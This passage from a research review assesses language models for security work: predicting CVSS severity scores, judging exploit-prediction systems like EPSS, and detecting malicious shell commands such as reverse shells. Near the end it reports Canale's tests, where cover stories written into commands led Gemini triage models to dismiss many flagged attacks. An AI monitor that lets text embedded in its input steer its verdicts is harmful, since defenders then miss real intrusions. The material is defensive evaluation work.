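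Few studies have tested severity models on vulnerabilities later than those in the training data. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* and concluded that randomly splitting data from a single period into training and test sets can't show how well a model will do on future vulnerabilities. They also found that language models' advantage over older methods was not stable across periods.

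NIST's change will make such tests harder. VLAI and similar models learn from official ratings, and a model trained only on the vulnerabilities that NIST still scores would learn from an unrepresentative sample. Researchers would also have no NIST ratings to check the model's predictions for low-priority vulnerabilities, where teams most need those predictions. Ratings from the organizations that submit CVEs can fill part of the gap, but a model trained on them will learn those organizations' scoring habits, including any tendency to underrate the severity of flaws in their own products.

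## Why do severity scores go wrong, and how sound are the human scores used as the standard?

Severity scores go wrong for three reasons. The report may leave out a fact that the score depends on, the model may misapply the scoring rules, or the reference score may be disputable. A benchmark counts all three as model errors. Experienced people often disagree about CVSS ratings and even change their own ratings, so a low benchmark score doesn't show how much of the error is the model's. Even a sound severity score measures the damage a flaw could do, not the chance that attackers will exploit it.

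### Missing facts, misread rules and doubtful labels

*Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of all three. One bug report on Nextcloud Desktop, a file-synchronization program, explained that folders could become readable or writable by anyone. It did not specify where an attacker would have to be, so the attack vector could have been local, adjacent or network. Someone who knows that Nextcloud stores and shares files online would choose "network", as the NVD did. Other reports contain little more than the output of a crash detector, so raters have to infer the impact from similar past flaws.

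In other cases the report is clear but the model misapplies the scoring rule. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants a script on a website that then runs in other visitors' browsers. The official CVSS examples rate the scope of such flaws as "changed", because the weakness is in the server but the damage happens in the browser. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mostly answered "unchanged". In one case, the model's explanation was that the server and the page belonged to the same application, which is reasonable but doesn't follow the official rule. The best result without examples was 11 of 72 correct, which rose to 59 when the prompt included similar scored cases.

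The human label can also be wrong. CVE-2023-39138 is a flaw in a ZIP library that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The vulnerability report mentions no effect on availability, but the NVD rates that impact "high", while the security company Snyk rates it "none". Pan and colleagues' own model agreed with Snyk, so its answer counted as an error against the NVD label. For another flaw, CVE-2023-29578, the NVD's score is 8.8 and Snyk's is 5.5.

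### Why bug bounty reports push scores up

Bug bounty reports contain more detail than official descriptions, but some of that detail can mislead a model. Companies pay outside researchers to report flaws and usually pay more for severe ones, so reporters have a reason to describe the worst that could happen. *Narratives Mislead* uses 4,281 public reports from Huntr and HackerOne. Its benchmark is 240 Huntr reports for which the vendor and the reporter had agreed on all eight ratings, and the rest are fine-tuning data.

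The eight models in the main test, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old. The best one chose the right severity tier for 49.6% of the reports, while always answering "Medium" scored 39.2% and a TF-IDF system scored 42.9%. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model raised accuracy to 56.3%, but the researchers chose its settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is biased upward.

Most of the wrong scores were too high. Depending on the model and the prompt, the predicted score exceeded the agreed one for 45% to 91% of the reports. With a worked example in the prompt, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports. This is partly because one plausible route to serious damage is enough to justify a high score, but justifying a low score requires ruling out every more serious outcome, and reports seldom contain the evidence for that. One combination of model and prompt, however,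 underestimated 47.9% of the reports.

The researchers compared the models' explanations with the CVSS rules and found three recurring violations:

- Models treated possible damage as if the report had demonstrated it. One report showed that an attacker could overwrite files and added that this might allow the attacker to plant a login key. The agreed confidentiality rating was "none", because the flaw disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable rating chose "high".
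- Models took serious damage as a sign that the scope had changed. An official CVSS example describes a Microsoft Word flaw that lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. The scope is "unchanged", because Word and the files fall under the same authority. All eight models answered "changed".
- Models filled gaps with the worst case. If a report did not explain who could call a vulnerable function, for instance, they tended to assume the most dangerous answer.

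These patterns come from a close reading of only four reports and the Word example. The last pattern isn't always a mistake, because the official guide tells raters to assume a reasonable worst case for software libraries. Models also get scope wrong in the other direction, as in the cross-site scripting cases, so they don't seem to place the boundary consistently.

### One report with four scores

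A small follow-up with newer models shows how hard it can be to tell an error from a defensible reading. A Huntr report described a web application that let users change an account's email address without entering the password. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the impact on confidentiality and integrity "high", reasoning that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account. The reporter had not claimed that an attacker could do this.

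The researchers then had another model, which could not see the reference scores, rewrite the report as a form. The form separated what the attacker gains, what the demonstration showed, what the reporter claims and what remains unknown. Given the form, Opus 5.5 still mentioned a possible takeover but rated both impacts "low".

| Source of the score | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Huntr, agreed by vendor and reporter | 8.1 | High |
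| Opus 5.5, original report | 6.1 | Medium |
| Opus 5.5, structured form | 4.2 | Medium |
| NVD | 3.5 | Low |

The original prediction was 2.6 points above the NVD's score, and the form cut that error to 0.7. But the prediction was already 2.0 points below Huntr's score, so lowering it increased that error to 3.9. The form's wording also affected the score, which dropped to 2.4 with an earlier version that stated outright that the reporter had not claimed a takeover.

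The two published scores differed for three of the four reports in this follow-up, and neither was consistently higher. Opus 5.5 could run code and calculated every score correctly from its ratings, so better arithmetic would not have resolved any of these disagreements.

### Making the model cite evidence

One proposed remedy makes the model find evidence in the report before it chooses a rating. Pan and colleagues' system, EAVA, first uses language models to summarize screenshots and long pieces of code and to add a description of the affected software. Then, for each rating in turn, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters lists the relevant clues, explains its reasoning and picks a value.

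No large collection of explained CVSS ratings existed, so the researchers created one from 6,446 GitHub bug reports. They gave a larger model each report with its correct rating and asked it to explain the rating from the text. Two experts checked 400 of the roughly 51,600 explanations and approved 391. EAVA was trained on these explanations, then with reinforcement learning that used a group comparison like Minerva's. Answers closer to the correct value earned a larger reward. If the right attack vector is "network", for example, that answer earns 1.5, "local" earns 0.83 and "physical" earns 0.5.

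The test used the newest tenth of the reports. F1 here gives more weight to common answers:

| System | Average F1 over the eight ratings | F1 for the severity tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with examples | 78.1% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with examples | 77.8% | 57.2% |
| Best earlier trained system | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| EAVA without written reasoning | 83.9% | 56.6% |
| EAVA without reinforcement learning | 84.8% | 61.7% |
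| Full EAVA | 87.4% | 67.2% |

EAVA beat the best earlier system by 8.5 points at predicting the severity tier. Without written reasoning, it did slightly worse than that system, which suggests that the reasoning improves accuracy as well as giving analysts something to check.

It is less clear that the evidence helps analysts catch mistakes. Eight security practitioners reviewed 320 of EAVA's ratings and chose the NVD's value in only 12 of the 36 cases where the two differed. Pan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is unlikely to mislead people, but there was no comparison group that worked without it. They also found that in 18 of the other 24 cases, the public information was not enough to settle the rating or the NVD's value was doubtful, so half of EAVA's 36 apparent errors may not have been errors.

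### Splitting the ratings between two models

Ma and colleagues propose a different remedy in VPre, the system that scores early bug reports, which predicts the damage from a flaw separately from how hard the flaw is to exploit. They argue that reports often state the damage in plain terms, such as "crash" or "information disclosure", while facts about the attacker's position and privileges are scattered over several sentences. To test this, they measured how closely the sentences in the reports resembled the official definition of each rating. Similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for scope and the three impact ratings, and 0.48 to 0.57 for the four exploitability ratings. VPre therefore uses small trained classifiers for scope and impact, and GPT-4o-mini for exploitability.

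Ma and colleagues' headline result is a 44.7% lower average error, but the comparison is with a classifier trained on finished NVD descriptions and never adapted to early reports. The fairer comparisons are with other versions of VPre:

| Version | Average error in the score, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini for all eight ratings | 1.04 |
| Both models, no filtering of irrelevant sentences | 0.96 |
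| One trained classifier for all eight ratings | 0.81 |
| Full VPre | 0.72 |

Removing irrelevant sentences cut the error by 0.24 points, while splitting the ratings cut it by 0.09 compared with a single classifier. Ma and colleagues did not test whether the smaller difference could be due to chance. They defend the split because it lowers the error in the final score, even though GPT-4o-mini was less accurate on its four ratings. This can happen if mistakes in different ratings offset each other, which is a weak reason to expect the same gain on other reports. The absolute errors may also be too low, because the reports date from 2002 to 2025 and the researchers divided them at random rather than by date.

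Filtering out irrelevant sentences and citing evidence are both better supported than splitting the ratings, but none of the three methods can supply a fact that nobody recorded.

### How consistently people rate

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work, and had an average of 6.5 years' experience with it, to rate four flaws each. The Scope metric caused the most trouble. For each of the five flaws where the researchers compared Scope ratings, about 60% of raters chose "unchanged" and 40% "changed". With that split, two randomly chosen raters would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

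One of the five was a stored cross-site scripting flaw, so most of these professionals made the same mistake as the language models in Pan and colleagues' test.

People also disagreed about the attack vector for a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a malicious PDF triggers. About 60% chose "local", the official answer, because the flaw is in the program that opens the file. The others chose "network", because the file usually arrives over a network. Such choices can change the severity tier. Suppose a flaw has low complexity, needs no privileges but does need a user's action, and has high impact on all three properties. It scores 7.8 (High) with a local attack vector and unchanged scope, but 9.6 (Critical) with a network vector and changed scope.

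Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their flaws again. The widely cited figure of 68% counts those who gave at least one flaw a different severity tier. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed. If each rating independently had a 43% chance of changing, about 68% of participants would change at least one (1 − 0.57² ≈ 0.68). Both figures may still be high for ordinary flaws, because the researchers deliberately chose cases that cause disagreement. Two of the four flaws were also minor weaknesses that some participants did not consider vulnerabilities, but excluding them hardly changes the result, since 25 of the remaining 59 ratings (42%) changed.

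Of the ratings that changed, 27 rose and 24 fell, so this kind of human inconsistency can't explain why most models in the bug bounty study gave severity scores that were too high.

Consulting the official documents while rating made participants more accurate, but over 30% had never done so. Experience did not improve accuracy. One participant admitted choosing a "physical" attack vector just to force a low score.

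### How accurate can a model be shown to be?

If the reference ratings are inconsistent, even a model that always chose the most defensible answer would lose points. The re-rating experiment gives a rough idea of how many. Let $p_k$ be the chance that a rater puts a given flaw in tier $k$. Two independent ratings agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$, which is at least the square of the largest $p_k$. No model can match a rating more often than by choosing that most likely tier, so

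$$\text{best possible accuracy}\le\sqrt{\text{agreement}}=\sqrt{\frac{67}{118}}\approx 0.75$$

A perfect model would therefore match these people's severity tiers at most about 75% of the time. This estimate comes from four difficult cases and assumes that people didn't remember their first answers when they rated the cases again. If they partly did, the true limit would be lower.

A model can agree with the NVD more often than people agree with one another, because the NVD's analysts share habits that a model can learn. EAVA reached an F1 of 97.6% for scope, a rating on which the answers of Wunder and colleagues' participants were close to random. Ullah and colleagues likewise argue that high accuracy mostly shows that a model can learn the pattern of published ratings, not that it judges severity better than an analyst. Wunder and colleagues cite an older survey in which 38% of people's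 ratings fell in a different tier from the NVD's. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini missed the NVD's tier about 30% of the time, on a newer version of CVSS, but this lower rate doesn't mean that it judges severity better than people do.

In Pan and colleagues' review, 18 of the 320 ratings (5.6%) were disputable. If every rating had the same independent chance of being disputable, about 63% of vulnerabilities would have no disputable rating among their eight (0.944⁸). A model that made no other mistakes would then appear to get the full vector wrong more than a third of the time. This figure is rough because the sample had only 40 vulnerabilities, but it suggests that part of the gap between Phi's 48.8% and a perfect score comes from disputable ratings rather than model errors.

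*Narratives Mislead* recommends that benchmarks collect several independent ratings for each report, with reasons, and accept any defensible answer. It notes that no existing benchmark records how much independent raters disagree about the same report. Without that information, nobody can tell how much of the shortfall in a model with 50% accuracy comes from model error and how much from human disagreement.

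### Severity and the chance of exploitation

Security teams often use CVSS to decide what to patch first, although the organization that maintains it, FIRST, warns that it measures severity and not risk. A severe flaw may never attract an attacker, and a moderate one may be in daily use. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared CVSS with three other public systems on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024:

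| System | Question it addresses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How much damage could the flaw do? | 0 to 10 |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | Will attackers exploit it in the next 30 days? | Probability from 0 to 1 |
| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | What should the organization do now? | Track, Track*, Attend or Act |
| Exploitability Index | Do the description and the product's history suggest exploitation? | 0 to 10 |

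The four systems prioritized vulnerabilities very differently, and only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four. Ties made the rankings even less useful, because CVSS gave so many vulnerabilities the same score that its "top 20" contained 198 of them.

Koscinski and colleagues also report that agreement between the systems was no better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.01 and 0.03. That test is rather harsh because it divides each scale into equal parts and checks whether a flaw falls in the same part of both. EPSS gives most flaws a probability below 10%, so a flaw with a CVSS score of 8 would rarely fall in the same part of both scales. When the researchers compared rankings, CVSS correlated weakly to moderately with EPSS and with the Exploitability Index. Some disagreement is desirable, since the systems are meant to measure different things.

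### How EPSS works

EPSS, also from FIRST, uses a statistical model to estimate each vulnerability's chance of exploitation from its age, vendor, description, CVSS ratings, online mentions and any published attack code. The estimates change daily. *CyLens* (2025) cites CVE-2024-27956, whose EPSS score jumped from 0.31% to 55.37% in February 2025. A CVSS base score would not change like this, because it describes fixed properties of the flaw.

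Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS is a poor predictor of exploitation. They examined 1,226 vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as exploited, using the EPSS score from the start of each month. Only 19.9% had reached an EPSS score of 50% before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score by then. By contrast, 12 of the 13 exploited flaws in the Microsoft sample had CVSS scores of at least 7.0.

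But CVSS gave similarly high scores to more than half of the 600 flaws, so it flagged most of the unexploited flaws along with the exploited ones. Good forecasts of rare events will also give low probabilities to many events that do happen. Suppose 39,000 vulnerabilities each have a 1% chance of exploitation and 1,000 have a 50% chance. Attackers would exploit about 390 of the first group and 500 of the second, so 44% of the exploited flaws would have scored 1% even though every probability was accurate.

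A fair test has to count both the exploited flaws that a system catches and the unnecessary work it creates. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) cites research in which EPSS clearly beat CVSS on both. Teams can also act on EPSS scores well below 50%. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) describes a test on 28,377 vulnerabilities in which a threshold of 8.8% had a recall of 48.9%. That is more useful than Koscinski and colleagues' figures suggest, but a team that patched only the flaws above the threshold would still miss about half of the exploited ones.

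### Can language models predict exploitation?

There is little evidence so far to support replacing EPSS with a language model. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* cites an experiment in which five pretrained language models without extra security training did poorly at predicting exploitation early. *CyLens* asked models to estimate EPSS scores up to three months before and after a reference date, and they were slightly less accurate for later dates than for earlier ones. That test measures how well a model reproduces EPSS scores, not how well it predicts attacks. Neither result covers the frontier models of late 2026.

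A description alone also lacks much of the evidence needed to predict whether attackers will use a flaw. That depends partly on events after disclosure, such as the release of working attack code, and EPSS takes in such signals every day. A language model would need the same information for a fair comparison. Ullah and colleagues found that language models tend to beat older methods when the evidence is mostly text, but only match them when a table of features already contains the answer. Language models might therefore be more useful for turning new reports and discussions into inputs for a statistical model than for making the forecast.

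## Can language models pick out malicious shell commands?

Language models can help find malicious commands, but few systems have shown a false alarm rate low enough for a real company's logs. The best results come from narrow detectors that look for one kind of attack. Google built one by using a large model to generate training examples for a simple classifier based on word patterns. Large models cost too much to run on every command. Using them to review only flagged commands filters out most of the false alarms but also some of the real attacks.

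### Why commands are hard to judge

Intruders use the same tools as administrators, as the earlier certutil example showed. Netcat (`nc`), a standard utility for making network connections, is another such tool. An administrator might run `nc -vz test.host 22` to check whether a server accepts connections on port 22. An intruder can use netcat to connect a company's machine to an outside server and attach a shell, the program that carries out typed commands. This arrangement, known as a reverse shell, lets whoever runs the server control the machine. The intruder's command differs from the administrator's only in a few options. *Robust Large-Scale Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells via Data Synthesis*, by Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues, cites research showing that attackers can use at least 30 legitimate Linux programs to create reverse shells.

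Fixed rules handle this variety poorly. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an engineer who compares a reverse shell with a harmless port check that triggered the same rule. Only the reverse shell contains `>&`, so the engineer changes the rule to require those symbols. This removes the false alarm, but the rule now misses another reverse shell that redirects its input and output differently.

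Commands also look little like ordinary text, because they are full of file paths, abbreviations and typing errors. Attackers often encode them as strings of apparently random characters. The standard Linux audit log may also omit the symbols that redirect output or link two programs, because it records a command after the shell has processed it.

Labelled attacks are scarce. An expert at Google spent several days searching the web, threat reports and logs for reverse shells and collected 70 malicious examples.

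### Scoring how unusual a command is

One basic method needs no labelled attacks. A model learns what normal commands look like, and the system flags the ones that differ most. Liu and Buford (2023), in *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT*, tried this on 90 days of keystroke logs from over 15,000 users of a company's production systems. The logs mixed the users' commands with the computers' replies, so software first had to separate them, which left 1.15 million sessions. The scoring then had four steps:

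1. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, learned the language of shell commands from scratch by filling in hidden words.
2. The trained model turned each session into a list of numbers.
3. Four standard outlier detectors each scored how far the session was from the rest.
4. The system put the four scores on the same scale and averaged them.

Lin and colleagues, who trained their command-line model on a week of commands from about 100,000 cloud machines, used principal component analysis. This technique finds the main patterns in the lists of numbers, compresses each list to those patterns and then tries to restore the original. The anomaly score is the size of the error:

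$$\text{score}(t)=\lVert W^{\top}W f(t)-f(t)\rVert^{2}$$

Here $f(t)$ is the list of numbers for command $t$, and $W$ is the matrix that compresses it. Common commands fit the main patterns, so their errors are small. A command that scanned every port at an address was among the ten highest-scoring of the 10 million test commands.

However, many of the high-scoring commands were harmless. One moved a very large number of files with complicated names, and another printed a long, meaningless text. Liu and Buford also found that longer sessions tended to score higher. In one of their three high-scoring examples, someone ran a disk-wiping script on a group of machines and changed their startup settings, but the disk wipe was preparation for installing new software. Scoring commands by how unusual they are can flag an administrator doing an unusual job and miss an intruder who types only common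 commands.

An anomaly detector also has no natural cutoff for which commands to investigate. If a company investigates the strangest 0.1% of 10 million daily commands, it will have 10,000 alerts a day, even when there is no attack. Liu and Buford say the highest-scoring sessions included significant cases that existing checks had missed, but they don't say how many, so we can't calculate precision.

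The security company Sophos collects over 50 million distinct commands a day from its customers. In *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, its employees Gelman and Bergeron ran anomaly detectors on these commands to find rare ones, removed near-duplicates and had OpenAI's o3-mini label each remaining command as harmless or malicious. Analysts checked a week of the labels and found that the "harmless" ones were almost always right. Gelman and Bergeron then added the rare but harmless commands to the training data of an ordinary classifier, so that it would stop treating unusual commands as attacks.

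This raised the classifier's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.89 (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) on expert-labelled commands from real incidents. AUROC rose only from 0.998 to 0.999 on ordinary data from the three weeks after training, so that easier test alone would not have revealed the problem or the improvement. The gain was smaller, from 0.71 to 0.77, for a classifier whose original labels came from simple rules. Gelman and Bergeron did not publish false positive rates, so the number of daily alerts is unknown.

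### Learning from labelled commands

The other basic method is to fine-tune a pre-trained model on labelled examples. Liu and Buford did this with their DistilBERT model, using at most 2,048 sessions of each kind. The most successful version first trained on pairs of sessions, learning to produce similar numbers if both were of the same kind and different numbers if they weren't. With 16 examples of each kind, it had a precision of 16% and a recall of 83%. With 2,048, these rose to 79% and 99%.

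At those rates, the model would flag about 390 sessions a day at this company, about 80 of them wrongly, which is a false positive rate of about 0.9%. But the calculation leaves out 29% of the sessions because Liu and Buford had no clear label for them.

These results are weak evidence that language models can detect attacks, because software, rather than experts, labelled the sessions. It searched them for suspicious keywords and called a session abnormal if it contained at least three different ones and normal if it contained none. The keywords include `ping`, `who`, `kill` and `chmod`, which administrators routinely use, so many "abnormal" sessions were probably ordinary maintenance. A short program that counted the different keywords would have matched the labels perfectly. The experiment shows that a pre-trained model can learn a category from a fairly small number of examples, which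 would be useful if experts chose the examples.

Lin and colleagues took their labels from a commercial detection product, which was closer to real use but caused other problems. They set their model's threshold low enough to catch nearly everything the product had caught, then checked what else it flagged. On average, 83% of these new detections were real intrusions. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring ones, 95% were real, rising to 99.8% when the model was also given the user's previous commands. Some of the new detections were variants of known attacks, such as an encoded command launched through Python, which the product missed even though it detected a similar one launched through Java.

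The reported precision over all detections was 99.4%. That figure assumes that the product's own alerts were all correct, so the 0.6% of detections that were wrong must all be new ones. If 16.8% of the new detections were wrong, they made up only about 3.6% of the total (0.006 ÷ 0.168). There must have been more than 1,000 new detections, since precision was higher in the top 1,000 than in the whole set. By this rough calculation, the model flagged at least 28,000 distinct commands in three days, or over 9,000 a day. Most were attacks that the product already reported, but more than 300 a day were new, including at least about 50 false alarms.

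Labels from an existing product also limit what a study can measure. If the product and the model both miss an attack, the study doesn't count it as a miss, and if both flag a harmless command, it counts as a success. Lin and colleagues report an F1 of 99.7% for their model and 98.7% for the product, but they compared the two only on commands that their model had flagged, so the model's recall was 100% by definition, as they acknowledge. The 83% result is more convincing because it covers commands for which the model could not simply copy the product.

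### When a large model writes the training examples

Momeni and colleagues, who work at Google, dealt with the shortage of labelled attacks by having a large model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write examples of both kinds. The process for reverse shells worked like this:

1. A security analyst described the malicious and harmless commands that the detector should learn to separate.
2. The model drew up a tree of techniques, arranged by program and by the features each technique uses. A second prompt asked what was missing, and the system added the answers to the tree.
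3. For each example, the system picked a branch of the tree and had the model propose several situations in which someone might use that technique.
4. The model wrote a command for one of these situations. Another prompt asked whether it was a plausible example, and then whether it was not. The system kept the command only if the two answers agreed that it was plausible.

This produced 10,000 malicious and 10,000 harmless commands in about 20 minutes. Momeni and colleagues trained a small classifier on them and tested it on a year of real investigations. Its best F1 was 95%, compared with 88% for a classifier trained on the human expert's collection. Training on only 100 generated commands gave an F1 of 83%, so the large number of examples was important.

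A small classifier that counted short sequences of words did as well as two that used neural networks to represent each command's meaning, so it didn't need to be a language model. Momeni and colleagues suggest this is because a reverse shell often depends on one short, telltale sequence. The word-counting classifier recognizes that sequence even inside a very long command, while a neural network's summary of the whole command can obscure it.

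In live use, the classifier sees only commands that match a deliberately loose rule. This table shows the average daily volumes for three detectors:

| Stage | Reverse shells | Hacking tools | Abuse of system tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the logs | 250 billion | 250 billion | 6 billion |
| Left after the loose rule | 70,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Left after the classifier | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cases for analysts, after merging duplicates | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

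Together, the three detectors give analysts fewer than one case a day from tens of thousands of machines. This is partly because the system sets its threshold to produce a chosen number of cases, so the low volume doesn't prove that the detectors are accurate.

A more informative test compared two versions of a reverse-shell classifier on a year of real commands. The first, trained only once, flagged 43 attacks and 107 false alarms, a precision of 29%. The second was retrained every day on the analysts' latest decisions, with less weight given to older ones. It found the same 43 attacks and 10 more, with 30 false alarms, a precision of 64%. This is the strongest evidence in the field that such a detector can work at a large company. But Momeni and colleagues don't report how many attacks the loose rule missed or how many both classifiers missed, so the detector's recall is unknown.

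Trizna and colleagues generated training commands without a language model. They turned over a hundred known reverse shells into templates with seven kinds of blanks, such as the address, the port and the shell, and filled the blanks with many values. They mixed the resulting commands with harmless ones from a real company's network. Two conventional classifiers trained on this data caught about 60% of reverse shells at a false positive rate of one in a million, or about 10 false alarms a day on a network with 10 million commands a day. Without the generated data, the detectors they tried caught at most a few percent at the same false positive rate.

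The false-alarm rate of one in a million is uncertain because the dataset has just over a million commands, and half of them are generated attacks. Even one false alarm among the harmless half would be a rate of nearly two in a million. The attacks in the test were also mostly artificial. Still, Trizna and colleagues were right to aim for such a low rate. They cite research in which a rate of one in 10,000 overwhelmed a round-the-clock team at a medium-sized company.

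### SENTINEL's four detection paths

Detectors for reverse shells ignore everything else an intruder might do. SENTINEL, which Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, published in September 2026, covers a wider range of malicious Windows commands. It examines each command in four ways:

- A BERT model represents the command's meaning.
- A second network looks at runs of three to five characters, which helps it to recognize encoded commands that BERT's tokenizer breaks into meaningless pieces.
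- A third component looks at up to five commands from the same hour. Listing users or reading a system setting is normal, but a series of such commands that ends with copying the password database is not.
- An anomaly detector learns to compress and restore BERT's representation of harmless commands and gives a high score to anything it restores badly.

A final classifier combines the results. Shoeb and colleagues trained and tested the system on 6,613 harmless and 436 malicious commands. Over half of the harmless commands came from 50 workstations at a company, and the rest came from public scripts and automated system tasks. The malicious commands came from reports on known attackers, exercises in which testers play the attacker, and a public catalogue of ways to abuse Windows tools.

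They also built a separate test from reports on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US infrastructure using ordinary Windows tools. It has 50 of the group's commands and 50 harmless ones that use the same tools. The counts below follow from the published accuracy and recall:

| Model | Accuracy on validation data | Volt Typhoon commands caught | Similar harmless commands flagged | Accuracy on disguised commands |
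|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 98.7% | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 66% |
| BERT | 99.3% | 29 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 72% |
| SENTINEL | 99.4% | 47 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 91% |

SENTINEL caught far more of the attacks than BERT with the same number of false alarms. Their validation results are almost identical, partly because 94% of the validation data is harmless. Training BERT on disguised commands raised its accuracy on the Volt Typhoon test from 74% to 84%, compared with 92% for SENTINEL, so more than half of SENTINEL's lead probably comes from the training data. The remaining difference is eight commands. Shoeb and colleagues warn that 24% of the malicious test commands resemble patterns in the training data.

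With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1% on the validation data, SENTINEL caught 82% of malicious commands, compared with 70% for BERT. At 10 million commands a day, that rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms, as in the earlier base-rate example. The rate is uncertain because the validation data included only about 990 harmless commands, so 0.1% is a single false alarm. The true rate could be over five times higher. Using the anomaly detector to raise its own alerts would add many more false alarms, because its threshold flags about 5% of harmless commands by design, or 500,000 a day at the same volume. The detector contributed almost nothing to the final classifier's accuracy, so a team would lose little by leaving its alerts off.

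### Reading a whole machine's logs

A large model can assess a command in context, including which program started it, what files it touched and where it connected. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first tried simply giving models the logs, with poor results. One set of logs came to about 33 million tokens, far too many for a single prompt. The models recognized known attack tools by name but missed one that the attacker had renamed. In logs without an attack, they tended to label uncommon but normal behaviour as malicious.

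Their system, SHIELD, therefore narrows the search before the model starts:

1. A small encoder model trained on normal activity scores each event, and the system keeps up to three half-hour periods with the strangest events.
2. A large model, DeepSeek-R1 by default, picks out highly suspicious commands from those periods.
3. Software adds the programs, files and addresses connected to those commands, up to 500 events.
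4. The system looks up how often the same commands appeared during normal operation and adds the counts to the prompt.
5. The large model describes the attack, its stages, and the programs, files and addresses involved.

Step 4 gives the model evidence of what is normal on that machine to help it tell rare commands from malicious ones. Removing this step sharply increased false positives.

Sun and colleagues tested SHIELD on 16 public logs from simulated attacks, not on a company's live data. Precision and recall here refer to individual events or items such as files and processes:

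| Logs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, CADETS system | 100% | 32% |
| DARPA, THEIA system | 96% | 55% |
| DARPA, TRACE system | 99.6% | 96% |
| NodLink, three logs | 41–88% | 21–58% |
| ATLASv2, ten logs | 91–100% | 60–93% |

SHIELD found at least part of the attack in every log, and an analyst can often trace the rest from there, so the low recall on some logs is less serious than it looks. Its errors are familiar ones, such as flagging a harmless program as malicious in an otherwise correct description of an attack. Someone had downloaded that program with certutil, which attackers often use to download files.

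The precision figures don't show how many alerts SHIELD would raise each day. Every test log contained an attack, so even a model that flagged activity too readily had a real one to find. Most machines have no attack on most days, but the first filter would still pass some of their activity to the large model, because the filter's threshold is only the average score of a normal period. If the large model then raised one false alert per machine per month, a company with 100,000 machines would get over 3,000 false alerts a day.

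A small laboratory test gives some idea of how often models mistake normal activity for attacks. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) gave three open models descriptions of 75 login scenarios and a list of seven warning signs. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 45 of the 51 suspicious scenarios, while a rule-based product caught 16. Llama also flagged 2 of the 24 normal scenarios (8.3%). That rate is very uncertain because there were so few normal scenarios, but it is far above one in a million.

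### Every command or only the flagged ones?

A small encoder model can process millions of commands a day at low cost. Gelman and Bergeron judged that a scaled-down version of their method, which ran such a model on a sample of 4 million commands a day, could use inexpensive rented graphics processors. They used hand-built features for the full 50 million. Momeni and colleagues ruled out even language models with tens of millions of parameters, which are tiny by current standards, at Google's volumes.

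Large models are much slower and more expensive than simple detectors. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports that simple detectors took a few millionths of a second per event, while two Gemini models took 0.9 and 6.1 seconds to review an alert and cost roughly 0.1 to 1 cent per alert. At those prices, reviewing 10 million commands a day one by one would cost about $10,000 to $100,000 daily, although a single command should be somewhat cheaper to review than an alert, which can include up to 25 events. Reviewing 10,000 flagged commands would cost only $10 to $100, and one model could work through them in sequence in 2.5 to 17 hours, which is a manageable delay. SHIELD's investigations cost 3 to 5 cents each and took from about one minute to several minutes.

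Canale built a simulated company, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems, and had the Gemini models review the alerts from a conventional detector. The models cut false alarms from 33 a day to about 3, but they also dismissed as harmless every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the detector had found.

If these rates held in the earlier example of 10 million commands with 100 attacks, the review would reduce false alarms from about 10,000 to 1,000 and attacks found from 90 to between 50 and 62. Precision would rise from under 1% to about 5%. Analysts would have far fewer alerts to read, but they would miss up to half of the attacks, and most alerts would still be false.

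Attackers can make this worse by writing an innocent explanation into a command or file path. Direct orders such as "classify as benign" rarely worked in Canale's tests, but cover stories did, such as one that described a debugging program as authorized for an urgent repair. When an attacker could see the verdict and try again, eight attempts were enough to get the cheaper Gemini model to dismiss 56% of the attacks it had previously flagged. Gemini 4, the stronger model, dismissed 17% within four attempts.

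Canale's best design limits what the model may decide. Alerts with very strong evidence go straight to analysts, and the model can dismiss the others only if it is at least 90% confident. With a better detector in front of it, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 18 to 6 a day and missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its decision. In three new simulations, it missed 4 of 23 such attacks. The model could not make up for weaknesses earlier in the system, which detected only 17% of attacks of types that its rules had not been tuned for. The simulation had about 49 attacks a day among 200 employees, far more than a real company would see, so these results are better evidence about the design than about the number of alerts to expect in practice.

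## How much does a reported score depend on the test itself?

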